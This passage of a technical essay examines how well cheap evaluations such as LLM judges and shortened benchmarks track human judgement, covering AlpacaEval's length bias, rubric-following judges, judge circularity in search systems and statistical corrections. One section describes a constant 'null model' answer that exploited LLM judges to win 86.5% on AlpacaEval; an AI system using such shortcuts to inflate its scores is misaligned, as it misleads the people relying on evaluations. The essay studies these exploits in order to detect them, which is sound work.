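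The pattern was much weaker when an LLM judge replaced the voters. Xu and colleagues reran AlpacaEval on 46 models with 20 different opponents. For every tier of opponent, the average τ was between 0.71 and 0.75 over all pairs, and between −0.01 and 0.14 for pairs less than 2 points apart. Opponents from the weakest tier gave the lowest τ over all pairs but the highest on close pairs. Mixing opponents at random, with the same total number of comparisons, did not help. Xu and colleagues found no clear rule for choosing an opponent, and their data don't seem to support one. A developer can still avoid the worst case by checking that the models of interest don't win almost all or almost none of their comparisons.

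### Counting WildBench's pairs

WildBench uses 1,024 real user requests to compare each model with three opponents of different strengths, then averages the results. Xu and colleagues report a τ of 0.90 over all pairs of models and 0.455 over pairs less than 2 points apart. They call the second figure decent and credit the use of several opponents, since using each opponent alone gave τ values of −0.33, 0.00 and −0.43.

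Their appendix lists the WildBench and Chatbot Arena scores of all 21 models, so it is possible to check this by hand. Of the 210 pairs, 198 are in the same order on both, 10 are reversed, and 2 tie on Chatbot Arena. This gives

$$\tau_b=\frac{198-10}{\sqrt{210\times208}}\approx0.90$$

Sorting the pairs by the gap between their WildBench scores shows where the 0.90 comes from.

| Gap on WildBench | Pairs | Same order | Reversed | Tied on Chatbot Arena |
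|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 2 points | 11 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 to 5 points | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 to 10 points | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| over 10 points | 171 | 168 | 1 | 2 |

More than four fifths of the pairs are over 10 points apart, and WildBench orders nearly all of those correctly. Of the other 39 pairs, it orders 30 correctly and 9 incorrectly, which gives a τ of 0.54.

The τ of 0.455 comes from 11 pairs, of which 8 match and 3 don't, giving $(8-3)/11$. Coin flips would match at least 8 of 11 pairs about 11% of the time. A 95% interval for the share of matching pairs runs from 39% to 94%, which corresponds to a τ between −0.22 and 0.88. This interval is too narrow because the pairs aren't independent. Three of the 11 come from comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo with one another. Each single-opponent figure comes from six to nine pairs. In their main comparison of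 benchmarks, Xu and colleagues sensibly left out WildBench's values for any margin with fewer than 15 pairs, and the same rule would have excluded all four of these numbers.

The table also shows why separate bands are better than a series of rising upper limits. The τ for "gaps under 10 points" mixes the 11 closest pairs with 20 pairs that are much further apart. With separate bands, a user can see how often the evaluation matches human judgement for gaps of a given size. Here, agreement does not improve steadily until the gap exceeds 10 points.

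### How low should the figure be?

Some drop is inevitable even for a good evaluation, because range restriction lowers agreement among similar models. How large a drop to expect follows from the overall correlation. Suppose that the new scores and the reference scores both follow a normal distribution and correlate at $r$, and that two models differ by $g$ standard deviations on the new evaluation. The expected difference between their reference scores is $rg$ standard deviations. Each reference score also varies around its expected value with a variance of $1-r^2$, so the difference varies with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}$. The chance that the reference puts the two models in the same order is therefore

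$$P=\Phi\left(\frac{rg}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the expected τ is $2P-1$. For an evaluation that correlates at 0.95 with its reference:

| Gap, in standard deviations | Pairs in the same order | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 54% | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 70% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 0.72 |
| 1 | 98% | 0.97 |

The formula predicts most of the drop in τ on close pairs that Xu and colleagues found for AlpacaEval. Their win rates for 20 models have a standard deviation of about 12 points, so a typical gap of 1 point within the 2-point margin is about 0.09 standard deviations. Length-controlled AlpacaEval's τ of 0.87 over all pairs corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.98. If its scores are spread about as widely as the win rates, the expected τ on close pairs is about 0.23, close to the observed 0.20. For the version without length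 control, the expected value is about 0.16 and the observed value was 0.32. WildBench's scores have a standard deviation of about 30 points and correlate at 0.97 with Chatbot Arena, so the expected τ is about 0.07. The observed τ of 0.455 is well above that, but 11 pairs are too few to show that the difference is real.

These judges' errors seem to be about the same size whether the models are similar or different, and a gap of 2 points is smaller than those errors. A low delta correlation therefore doesn't mean that the judges work worse on similar models. But a 2-point improvement on AlpacaEval is still poor evidence of a better model, which the overall τ of 0.87 doesn't show.

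Errors in the reference also lower the figure. If the evaluation gets the true order of a close pair right with probability $p$, the reference does so with probability $q$, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$. The expected τ is then

$$\tau=(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

If the reference is right about 70% of close pairs, even a perfect evaluation will have a τ of only 0.4.

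This is probably a minor problem for WildBench. The 11 close pairs are between 8 and 52 points apart on Chatbot Arena, which would have separated ten of them if its confidence intervals had been about ±5 points, as they were for the leaders in September 2026. It could be the main problem for current models, because the top ten that month were within about 15 points of each other.

### Making a better test for close pairs

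The usual leaderboards have too few close pairs of models to estimate a delta correlation precisely. Estimating it to within about 0.2 takes roughly 100 independent pairs. In the WildBench data, 5% of pairs were within 2 points, so a developer would need about 64 models to get 100 close pairs, and more in practice because pairs that share a model are not independent.

A cheaper approach is to create close pairs from the deliberate variations of one model that Wei recommends, and ask people to compare their answers directly. Deutsch and colleagues recommend collecting human judgements on similar systems instead of rating many systems of very different quality. Showing that people prefer one version 53% of the time rather than 50% takes about 1,100 votes on that pair. Collecting that many votes per pair is expensive for 100 pairs but feasible for ten, and those ten would at least match the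 decisions that the developer uses the evaluation for.

Whatever the source of the pairs, the developer should report the number of pairs in each band next to its τ, and ideally the expected τ from the formula. An observed τ far below the expected one would suggest that the evaluation is particularly weak at comparing similar models, for example because its judge can't tell two good answers apart.

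### Discriminability without a measure of noise

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, also score benchmarks on whether they tell models apart, but without using confidence intervals. They tested 11 models on 15 benchmarks and gave each benchmark a *discriminability score*:

$$DS=\frac{\sigma}{\bar s}\sqrt{q}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the models' scores, $\bar s$ is their average, and $q$ is the share of model pairs that differ by more than 2 percentage points. Separately, they measured rank agreement, a benchmark's average τ with the other benchmarks in its subject area.

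A benchmark can score high on one of the two measures and low on the other. ARC, a set of school science questions, tied for the highest rank agreement of all 15 benchmarks (0.79) but had the lowest discriminability (0.11). The 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, had the lowest rank agreement (0.52) but one of the highest discriminability scores (0.74). These results seem to show clearly that a benchmark can rank models correctly without separating them, or separate them without ranking them correctly.

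However, much of the contrast comes from the formula, which divides by the average score and so penalises easy benchmarks. The models averaged 87% on ARC and 19% on AIME, so the same spread in percentage points counts more than four times as much on AIME. This is arbitrary. If the benchmarks were scored by the share of *wrong* answers, the gaps between models would be the same, but the averages would be 13% and 81%, and the discriminability scores would be 0.73 for ARC and 0.18 for AIME.

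The formula also ignores noise, counting any two models that don't tie exactly as different. AIME has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points. With ordinary 95% confidence intervals, AIME separates 13 of the 55 pairs of models. If ARC here means its challenge set of 1,172 questions, the same method separates about 41 pairs. By this measure, ARC is much better than AIME at telling these models apart, although it can't distinguish the top five, which all scored between 93% and 95%.

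The difference in rank agreement is also less certain than it looks. The appendix to *Benchmark²* lists the τ between every pair of benchmarks in each subject, and averaging them gives about 0.74 for ARC and 0.67 for AIME, both with wide confidence intervals. Qian and colleagues recommend a minimum discriminability of 0.2. A developer who applied this minimum would reject ARC for being easy, but the better reason to reject it is that the strongest models' scores are close together near the top of the scale.

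### What a combined index can hide

A high score on a combined index doesn't show that a model can do the work a user cares about. Hong's article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which Epoch AI published in November 2026, compared six models on tasks from the work of the group's staff. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

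In October, Epoch AI had tested the previous versions of the two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and both averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this means their output met 65% of the requirements for a human employee's work, and that only a score of 100% would make it safe to hand over the task.

A combined index can also produce a near-tie by averaging differences that go in opposite directions. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the whole index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering benchmarks alone. Adding more benchmarks of the same kinds would make the overall scores more precise, but no more informative for someone who only needs a model for software engineering.

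One pair of models is not enough to show that the index separates close competitors poorly. An overall ranking on realistic tasks can also hide a weakness in one field. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, but describes it as bad at software engineering. Someone choosing between two models with similar overall scores would learn more from a few dozen graded examples of their own work than from measuring the gap on the index more precisely.

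## Checking whether agreement survives shortcuts and optimisation

An LLM judge can rank models in the same order as people while rewarding something that people hardly care about. If better models happen to write longer answers, a judge that rewards length will rank them roughly correctly. The agreement ends when developers discover that longer answers score higher and start padding their models' answers.

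A small calculation shows how far the coefficient can fall. Let $Q$ be a model's quality and $L$ the typical length of its answers, each scaled to a variance of 1, with a correlation of $c$ between them. If the human reference measures $Q$ exactly and the judge's score is $Q+L$, the two correlate at

$$r=\frac{1+c}{\sqrt{2+2c}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

If length and quality correlate at $c = 0.8$, $r$ is 0.95. If every developer then pads answers until length is uncorrelated with quality ($c = 0$), $r$ falls to 0.71. If the developers of weak models pad the most, so that $c = -0.5$, $r$ falls to 0.5. The judge and the spread of quality among the models are the same in all three cases. The fall in $r$ is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

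### AlpacaEval's preference for long answers

AlpacaEval 2.0 is the best-documented case. It compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. A model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer.

The developers had measured early on how often the judge chose longer answers. They had crowd workers compare answers to about 650 instructions, with four workers on each. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, a rule that always picks the longer answer matched the majority of workers 62.2% of the time, while a single worker matched the majority of the others 65.7% of the time. Random choice would match about 50% of the time, so the rule achieved more than three quarters of a single worker's improvement over chance. When one answer was clearly longer, the original GPT-4 judge chose it 68% of the time and the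 workers chose it 64% of the time.

According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), AlpacaEval's developers did not control for length because people, like the judge, tended to prefer longer answers. But the public leaderboard then gave other developers a reason to exploit the judge's preference. To test how easy this was, Dubois and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, asking models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible.

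| Model | Win rate: detailed, standard, concise | Length-controlled: detailed, standard, concise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3, 50.0, 22.9 | 51.6, 50.0, 41.9 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2, 15.8, 9.4 | 33.8, 30.2, 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4, 15.7, 9.2 | 30.3, 25.3, 18.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6, 18.3, 13.7 | 23.2, 23.7, 23.0 |

Without length control, changing the wording of one sentence moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 41 points. The benchmark's ranking had a Spearman's ρ of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's at the time, but that correlation did not reveal the problem.

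### The regression behind length control

Dubois and colleagues wanted to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the opponent's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model $m$, opponent $b$ and instruction $x$,

$$P(m\text{ wins})=\operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

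Here $\theta$ is a model's general strength, $\ell$ is the length of its answer and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function levels off, so very large differences in length count for little more than large ones. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the instruction, $\gamma_x$, which affects some models more than others.

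The length-controlled win rate comes from setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions:

$$\text{win rate}=100\times\frac{1}{805}\sum_x\operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Swapping the two models flips the sign of every term, so their win rates still add up to 100%, and the opponent still scores 50% against itself. Dividing the win rate by length would lose these properties.

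The correction made the scores much less sensitive to the added sentence, as the table shows. It also reordered the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places, while an open model tuned on preferences, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell eight. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with the developers of open models having exploited the bias.

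ρ with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This increase became the benchmark's main selling point, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment with concise and detailed answers, which changed length directly. The bootstrap p-value for the increase was 0.07, so it could be due to chance. The increase is also a little surprising, because Chatbot Arena did not yet control for style and its voters liked long answers too. If the increase is real, the judge must have overvalued length more than the voters did.

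Length control can also remove credit for detail that readers want. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues) splits the win rate into a part that doesn't depend on length, such as correctness, and a part that reflects how much information the answer contains. In its experiments, length affected verdicts through the amount of information. Neither the regression nor Arena's style control can separate useful detail from padding.

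Correcting for length can also create a new loophole. Because the length coefficient $\phi$ is estimated separately for each model, the regression can wrongly attribute a model's poor results to short answers. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and keeping only the good ones that were about as long as the opponent's. The altered answers had an ordinary win rate of 3.7% but a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. Penalising large values of $\phi$ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate.

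### A constant answer with an 86.5% win rate

Length control removes one known shortcut, but a judge may have others that nobody has thought to measure. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested a "null model" that gave the same answer to every instruction. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% against GPT-4 Turbo's real answers. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues assumed the benchmarks' questions were private, so keeping them secret would not have prevented these scores.

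According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software company Klu, the null model is still the highest entry in the official results, now labelled "(adversarial)". The maintainers last updated the leaderboard on 27 December 2024. In August 2025 they added an option to use GPT-4.1 as the judge, but scores from a different judge aren't comparable with the published ones. The label stops readers from mistaking the null model for a real one, but it doesn't identify other entries that may have exploited the same judge less obviously.

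Several of the highest ordinary entries are versions or combinations of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, with length-controlled win rates of 75% to 79%. GPT-4o led a July 2024 snapshot with 57.5%. Klu warns against comparing the snapshots directly, and tuning may well have improved the Gemma models. Still, it seems unlikely that users would have preferred a model of that size to GPT-4 Turbo three times out of four.

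### Why ordinary models could not expose the flaw

A correlation over ordinary models depends only on the scores that the judge gives to those models' answers. A second judge that gave the same verdicts on those answers but rejected the constant answer would also have a ρ of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena. The two judges would still have equal coefficients with 38,000 ordinary models instead of 38, because all of those models try to answer the question. Separability and delta correlation can't distinguish the two judges either.

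Even if the null model had been added to the 38 models, ranking first on AlpacaEval and last with human voters, ρ would have fallen only from 0.98 to about 0.83, assuming no ties. Many papers would report that as good agreement. A correlation averages over models, but a single bad model with the top score is enough to show that a high score doesn't guarantee a good model.

So the 0.98 correlation supports only the claim that AlpacaEval ranked the models of early 2024 much as voters did, given how developers had trained them. It is not evidence that the agreement would hold for models built to score well on AlpacaEval. This matters because the benchmark had become a main measure of progress in training papers.

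### Five criteria that behave like one

Many judges follow a rubric, a list of criteria such as correctness and style. A rubric should make shortcuts less likely because the judge has to consider each criterion in turn. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges on Arena-Hard base their verdicts on the rubric. Four LLMs compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict.

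The rankings on the five criteria were nearly the same, with correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. Some of this agreement may be genuine, since a stronger model can be more correct, more complete and safer. But it could also be a halo effect, where the judge forms one general impression and bases every score on it. Either way, the five scores provide little more information than one.

Feuer and colleagues then tried to predict each overall verdict from the same judge's five criterion scores. They ran one linear regression on the scores alone and another with squared and interaction terms added, and used whichever fitted better.

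| Judge | Variance in verdicts left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Some of the unexplained variance has causes other than judges ignoring the rubric. The verdict has only five levels, and rounding would account for about 8% of the variance if verdicts had a standard deviation of one level. The program also recorded "no preference" when it couldn't extract a score, so a judge with badly formatted output would seem to follow the rubric less closely than it did. But these effects seem too small to explain the highest figures, unless extraction failed very often.

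When Feuer and colleagues applied the same regression to the models' final scores, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance, so the problem was not visible in the final ranking. They argue that the Bradley–Terry step, which turns verdicts into scores, hides the uncertainty in the verdicts.

Averaging over Arena-Hard's 500 prompts probably explains more, because it cancels most random errors. The flexible regression explained 100% of the variance in the final scores, but it has 21 coefficients, so it would fit the scores of any 21 models perfectly. The high figures are therefore little evidence that the rubric worked. Averaging would not remove a consistent halo effect, so the ranking would look equally stable whether the judge's general impression came from correctness or from confident prose.

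These results cover one benchmark and four judges that are old by late 2026. None of the four is GPT-4 Turbo, the judge used for Arena-Hard's original figures. Feuer and colleagues also adapted the rubric to collect separate scores. When judges scored one criterion at a time, the scores changed a lot but the ranking of models did not. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to current judges, but anyone who says that a judge follows a rubric can easily run the same regression on its verdicts.

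### When the system contains its own judge

Developers can weaken a benchmark without targeting it. Search engines and chatbots increasingly use an LLM judge internally to choose between candidate answers or to filter training data. If the evaluation uses the same judge, or a similar one, the system has in effect already been optimised for that judge's preferences. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) calls this circularity and measures it on entries to a 2024 search competition run by TREC, a long-standing series of such events.

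The judge was UMBRELA, an LLM-based program that grades how relevant a document is to a query. On the top 60 original entries, it agreed well with human assessors (Kendall's τ = 0.84). Dietz and colleagues then reordered each entry's documents by UMBRELA's grades, which generally improved the results according to the human assessments.

But UMBRELA was no longer a good evaluator of the reordered results. Its τ with the human ranking fell to 0.63, and to 0.44 among the top 20. With UMBRELA's grades, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on NDCG, which rewards placing relevant documents near the top and has a maximum of 1. The same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human grades.

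This was close to a worst case, because the systems used the same grades as the evaluation. Giving every system the same final step also made them more alike, so τ would probably have fallen somewhat even with an independent judge, but this range restriction can't easily explain the near-perfect scores. A fairer test would also have scored the reordered results with a second, unrelated judge. One of the original entries, which already contained an LLM judge, also scored higher with UMBRELA (0.81) than with people (0.63).

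Dietz (2026), in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues that this will happen across the whole field. Researchers validate a judge on existing systems, few of which contain LLM judges. The good result encourages developers to build similar judges into their own systems, and those systems do improve. The judge then has to evaluate systems unlike those it was validated on, and may rank worse systems above better ones. Dietz calls this a "co-adaptation spiral", and it can happen without anyone cheating.

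Dietz sets four conditions for trusting a judge:

- The judge and the system have no model family, prompts or training signals in common.
- The judge answers narrow questions that people can inspect, instead of giving one overall grade.
- The evaluation relies on human material that an LLM couldn't guess, such as a list of facts that a good answer must contain.
- People repeat the validation on new systems in every evaluation cycle.

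The designer of an evaluation controls the last three, but the first depends on what other developers build. Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one model family for evaluation, or taking a majority vote of several judges, excluding any related to the system under test. They also suggest concealing the judge's identity and prompt, and changing judges regularly. Dietz is less hopeful about such measures, because developers can build an ensemble or varied prompts into their systems too.

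Dietz argues that human judgement can't become a reusable component in the way an LLM judge can. That is true of a fresh assessment, but developers train models on large collections of human votes, and Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for Chatbot Arena's voters. Developers can therefore optimise for human ratings too, although this is harder than optimising for an LLM judge.

Cheap judges are still useful. AlpacaEval's crowd workers cost $300 per 1,000 comparisons and took about ten hours, while the original GPT-4 judge cost under $14 and took 24 minutes. A team that tests dozens of changes a week can't wait for human judgements each time. Canva, a design software company, tests its search engine with artificial documents and searches, partly because its developers may not read users' private files. It uses the results to reject bad changes quickly, then tests the remaining ones on real users.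 Letting a bad change through the first stage does little harm, since it still has to pass the second. AlpacaEval's documentation similarly recommends the benchmark for frequent tests during development but not for deciding whether to release a model.

### Testing for shortcuts directly

The most direct test is to edit a set of answers so that only their style changes, for example their length, headings or tone, and compare the scores. The test should also swap the order of the answers, since a judge can be very consistent and still favour one position. People need to check a sample of the edits to confirm that the substance hasn't changed, because a request for "more detail" can change it. The shift in score limits what the evaluation can show. If adding headings raises the score by five points, a two-point lead is poor evidence of a better model. Inserting factual errors without changing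 the style is just as useful, because the score should fall.

The next check is to score deliberately bad systems. One can give the same polite sentence to every question, and another can return nothing. A third can pair a strong model's answers with the wrong questions, which keeps the length, fluency and formatting but removes the relevance. All of them should score near the bottom. Their scores belong in a separate table, because a correlation over many ordinary models would dilute even a total failure. Passing this check is only a minimum requirement, because a system designed to exploit the evaluation could still score well. Zheng and colleagues designed their constant answer to win, and an ordinary polite sentence might well have lost. It is therefore worth asking someone outside the team to spend a few days trying to get a high score without good answers.

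Using judges from other model families can show whether a ranking depends on one judge's preferences. Dubois and colleagues had three judges compare models against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | Win rate, Mistral Large as judge | Claude 3 Opus as judge | GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 47.5 | 43.3 | 40.4 |
| Mistral Large | 45.5 | 28.2 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 34.3 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
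| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28.9 | 16.7 | 19.3 |

Every judge ranks the models in the same order, which Dubois and colleagues find reassuring. But Mistral Large gave itself a win rate 12.8 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo gave it, and raised the other three models' win rates by about 7 points on average. Claude 3 Opus raised its own by 2.9 points and lowered the others' by an average of 5.6. These differences suggest that both judges favour their own answers by roughly 6 to 8 points, although GPT-4 Turbo's own biases affect the comparison. The order survived because most of these models were far apart, and closer competitors could have changed places. Agreement between judges from different model families doesn't prove validity, because they may all be biased towards long answers.

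Finally, once a benchmark has become a target, it needs new human ratings of models released since then. Dietz and colleagues warn that raters who see an LLM's verdict first tend to approve it, and they suggest planting wrong verdicts to check that raters are paying attention. Rating without seeing the verdict avoids this bias, but the University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* points out that people find it hard to grade long answers against a complex rubric and may change their criteria as they go. It recommends having experts list the facts that an answer must contain and using an LLM only to look for them. The recommendation comes from researchers who are developing such a method, but it uses people for the part that is hardest to automate.

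With the new ratings, the developer can fit a line that predicts human scores from benchmark scores, using only models released before the benchmark became popular. If later models consistently fall below the line, people like them less than the earlier pattern would predict from their benchmark scores. With ten later models, the average shortfall would need to be at least about two thirds of the line's typical error to stand out from chance. The best models to rate first are those whose benchmark scores have risen fastest.

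## Using a validated evaluation in place of human ratings or a full benchmark

Collecting new human ratings for every model would cancel most of the savings from a cheap evaluation, so a developer who has validated one will eventually want to use it alone. They might run 100 questions instead of 1,000, publish an LLM judge's verdicts instead of human ones, or choose an agent before anyone has seen it work. A correlation coefficient doesn't show how often the substitute will lead to wrong decisions, or how serious the mistakes will be.

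Both are easy to estimate in simple cases. Suppose a team picks the better of two models using 100 questions drawn at random from a 1,000-question benchmark, and that on 20% of the questions one model is right and the other is wrong. The gap between their scores on the subset then has a standard error of about 4.2 percentage points.

| Gap on the full benchmark | Chance of picking the worse model | Average loss |
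|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 45% | 0.2 points |
| 2 points | 32% | 0.6 points |
| 5 points | 12% | 0.6 points |
| 10 points | 1% | 0.1 points |

The average loss is the gap between the two systems multiplied by the chance of choosing the wrong one. The subset often misranks close pairs, but those mistakes lose few points, and it rarely misranks a pair 10 points apart. The average loss is at most about 0.7 points whatever the gap, which may be fine for choosing between two drafts of a prompt. The subset is too unreliable to justify announcing a 2-point lead, because it would reverse a real 2-point lead about a third of the time.

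### Shortened benchmarks

The simplest way to shorten a benchmark is to draw questions at random and average the scores. Other methods use the answers of past models. Anchor Points, for example, groups questions that the same models tend to get right, keeps one question from each group and weights it by the group's size.

Developers usually validate a subset by correlating its scores with those on the full benchmark. The result is high partly because the full benchmark contains the subset. Let $V_T$ be the variance of the models' true abilities and $V_E$ the variance of the random error on one question. A subset of $k$ questions has a score variance of $V_T+V_E/k$, and the full set of $N$ questions has $V_T+V_E/N$. Because the $k$ questions count towards both scores, the covariance is also $V_T+V_E/N$, so

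$$r=\sqrt{\frac{V_T+V_E/N}{V_T+V_E/k}}$$

If all the models are equally good, $V_T$ is zero and $r=\sqrt{k/N}$. Half of a benchmark that measures only noise would therefore correlate at 0.71 with the whole. Correlating the subset with the questions left out avoids this problem and would give a correlation of about zero here. Neither correlation shows whether the full benchmark is good, since the subset shares its faulty answer keys and weak tests.

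*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong et al., 2026) compared random selection of questions with more elaborate methods on 70 benchmarks. Its method, BestRand, draws a random pool of questions four times the size of the intended subset and has five existing models answer all of them. It then draws 128 random subsets from the pool and keeps the one where the five models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool.

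On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, BestRand barely improved the ranking. Averaged over subsets containing 5% to 50% of the questions, Spearman's $\rho$ with the ranking from all the questions was 0.966 for random subsets and 0.967 for BestRand. But BestRand reduced the average error in a model's score, which also includes 2% subsets, from 3.88 to 2.87 points. The 44 text benchmarks show the same pattern.

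| Share of questions kept | $\rho$, random | $\rho$, BestRand | Score error, random | Score error, BestRand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.855 | 0.857 | 4.60 points | 3.92 points |
| 10% | 0.903 | 0.904 | 3.17 points | 2.67 points |
| 20% | 0.941 | 0.942 | 2.11 points | 1.73 points |
| 50% | 0.978 | 0.978 | 1.05 points | 0.85 points |

The paper's theory explains why. Language models tend to fail on the same questions, so a subset that happens to be easy raises every model's score. This shared shift doesn't change the ranking, but it can produce large errors in the scores, and testing more models doesn't average it out. BestRand mainly removes this shift.

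The shift cancels out when a team runs two models on the same subset and compares them, but not when the team compares its model's subset score with a rival's published score on the full benchmark. Authors should therefore report the score error as well as the rank correlation.

BestRand has a real but modest advantage in score error. By the usual sampling formula, a random subset with about 35% more questions would do as well. A 100-question BestRand subset therefore saves about 35 answers for each model evaluated, but building it takes 2,000 answers from the five existing models, so the method reduces the total number of answers only after about 57 models. It requires fewer new answers if someone has already published those from the existing models.

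Some benchmarks are hard to shorten by any method. On GPQA, $\rho$ averaged only 0.652 for random subsets and 0.659 for BestRand. For random 5% subsets, it was 0.43. One likely reason, based on the formula for $r$, is that the models' true scores on GPQA were close together.

Methods that learn more from past models can be less accurate on newer ones. Ling and colleagues used older models to build subsets of questions, then tested the subsets on newer models. Random subsets had an average error of 2.01 points, compared with 2.15 for ZipBench and 2.27 for TinyBenchmarks, two methods that group similar questions. BestRand had a lower average error than all three, at 1.73 points.

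Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, are more optimistic about learning from past results. They treat each question as a variable that may help predict a model's full score. Their method starts with the question whose results are most informative about past models' full scores, then keeps adding informative questions that overlap little with those already chosen. A regression then predicts a new model's full score from its answers to the chosen questions, and one version lets pairs of questions count jointly.

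With 30 past models and 5% subsets, this gave smaller errors and better rankings than existing methods. Much of the gain came from the regression. When Bowyer and colleagues added it to the older methods, those also improved greatly, except when they had results from very few past models.

That exception probably explains much of the apparent disagreement, because the main comparisons by Ling and colleagues gave every method only five past models. But a regression also assumes that new models will fail in the same pattern as old ones. If a new model is unusually good at a kind of question that the subset leaves out, its predicted score won't reflect the improvement. A developer with results from dozens of models should try the regression and test it on models released later than the ones used to fit it. The regression should beat a random subset of the same size. Ling and colleagues still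 recommend the full benchmark for final results.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Suppose an LLM judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, the judge accepts 90% of the 60% that are correct and 20% of the 40% that are wrong, and reports

$$0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.2=0.62$$

or 62%. The error is larger for very weak and very strong models. A true accuracy of 20% appears as 34%, and 95% appears as 86.5%. If the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model, all gaps shrink by 30% but the order stays the same. Sampling error aside, the judge's scores would then correlate perfectly with people's, so the usual validation would miss the problem.

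A small sample that people have labelled is enough to correct it. Write $\theta$ for the true accuracy, $p$ for the share of answers that the judge accepts, $q_1$ for its accuracy on correct answers and $q_0$ for its accuracy on wrong ones. Then

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

In the example, this gives $(0.62+0.80-1)/0.70=0.60$. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this correction, with $q_0$ and $q_1$ estimated from the labelled sample.

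The correction makes the result less precise. It divides by $q_0+q_1-1$, which magnifies the sampling error in $p$, and the estimates of $q_0$ and $q_1$ add errors of their own. If the judge grades $n$ answers and people label $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ wrong ones, differentiating the formula for $\theta$ with respect to each estimate gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\frac{\theta^2q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

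With 1,000 judged answers and a separate labelled sample of 120 correct and 80 wrong ones, the corrected score has a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with 1.5 for the judge's raw score. If the 200 labelled answers are a random sample of the model's output, the labels alone give a more precise estimate than the corrected score, with a standard error of 3.5 points.

So a judge has to be quite accurate before this correction is worth using on a random sample. Lee and colleagues checked several judges on Chatbot Arena data and found none accurate enough to give a lower variance than human labels alone, although the stronger judges came closer.

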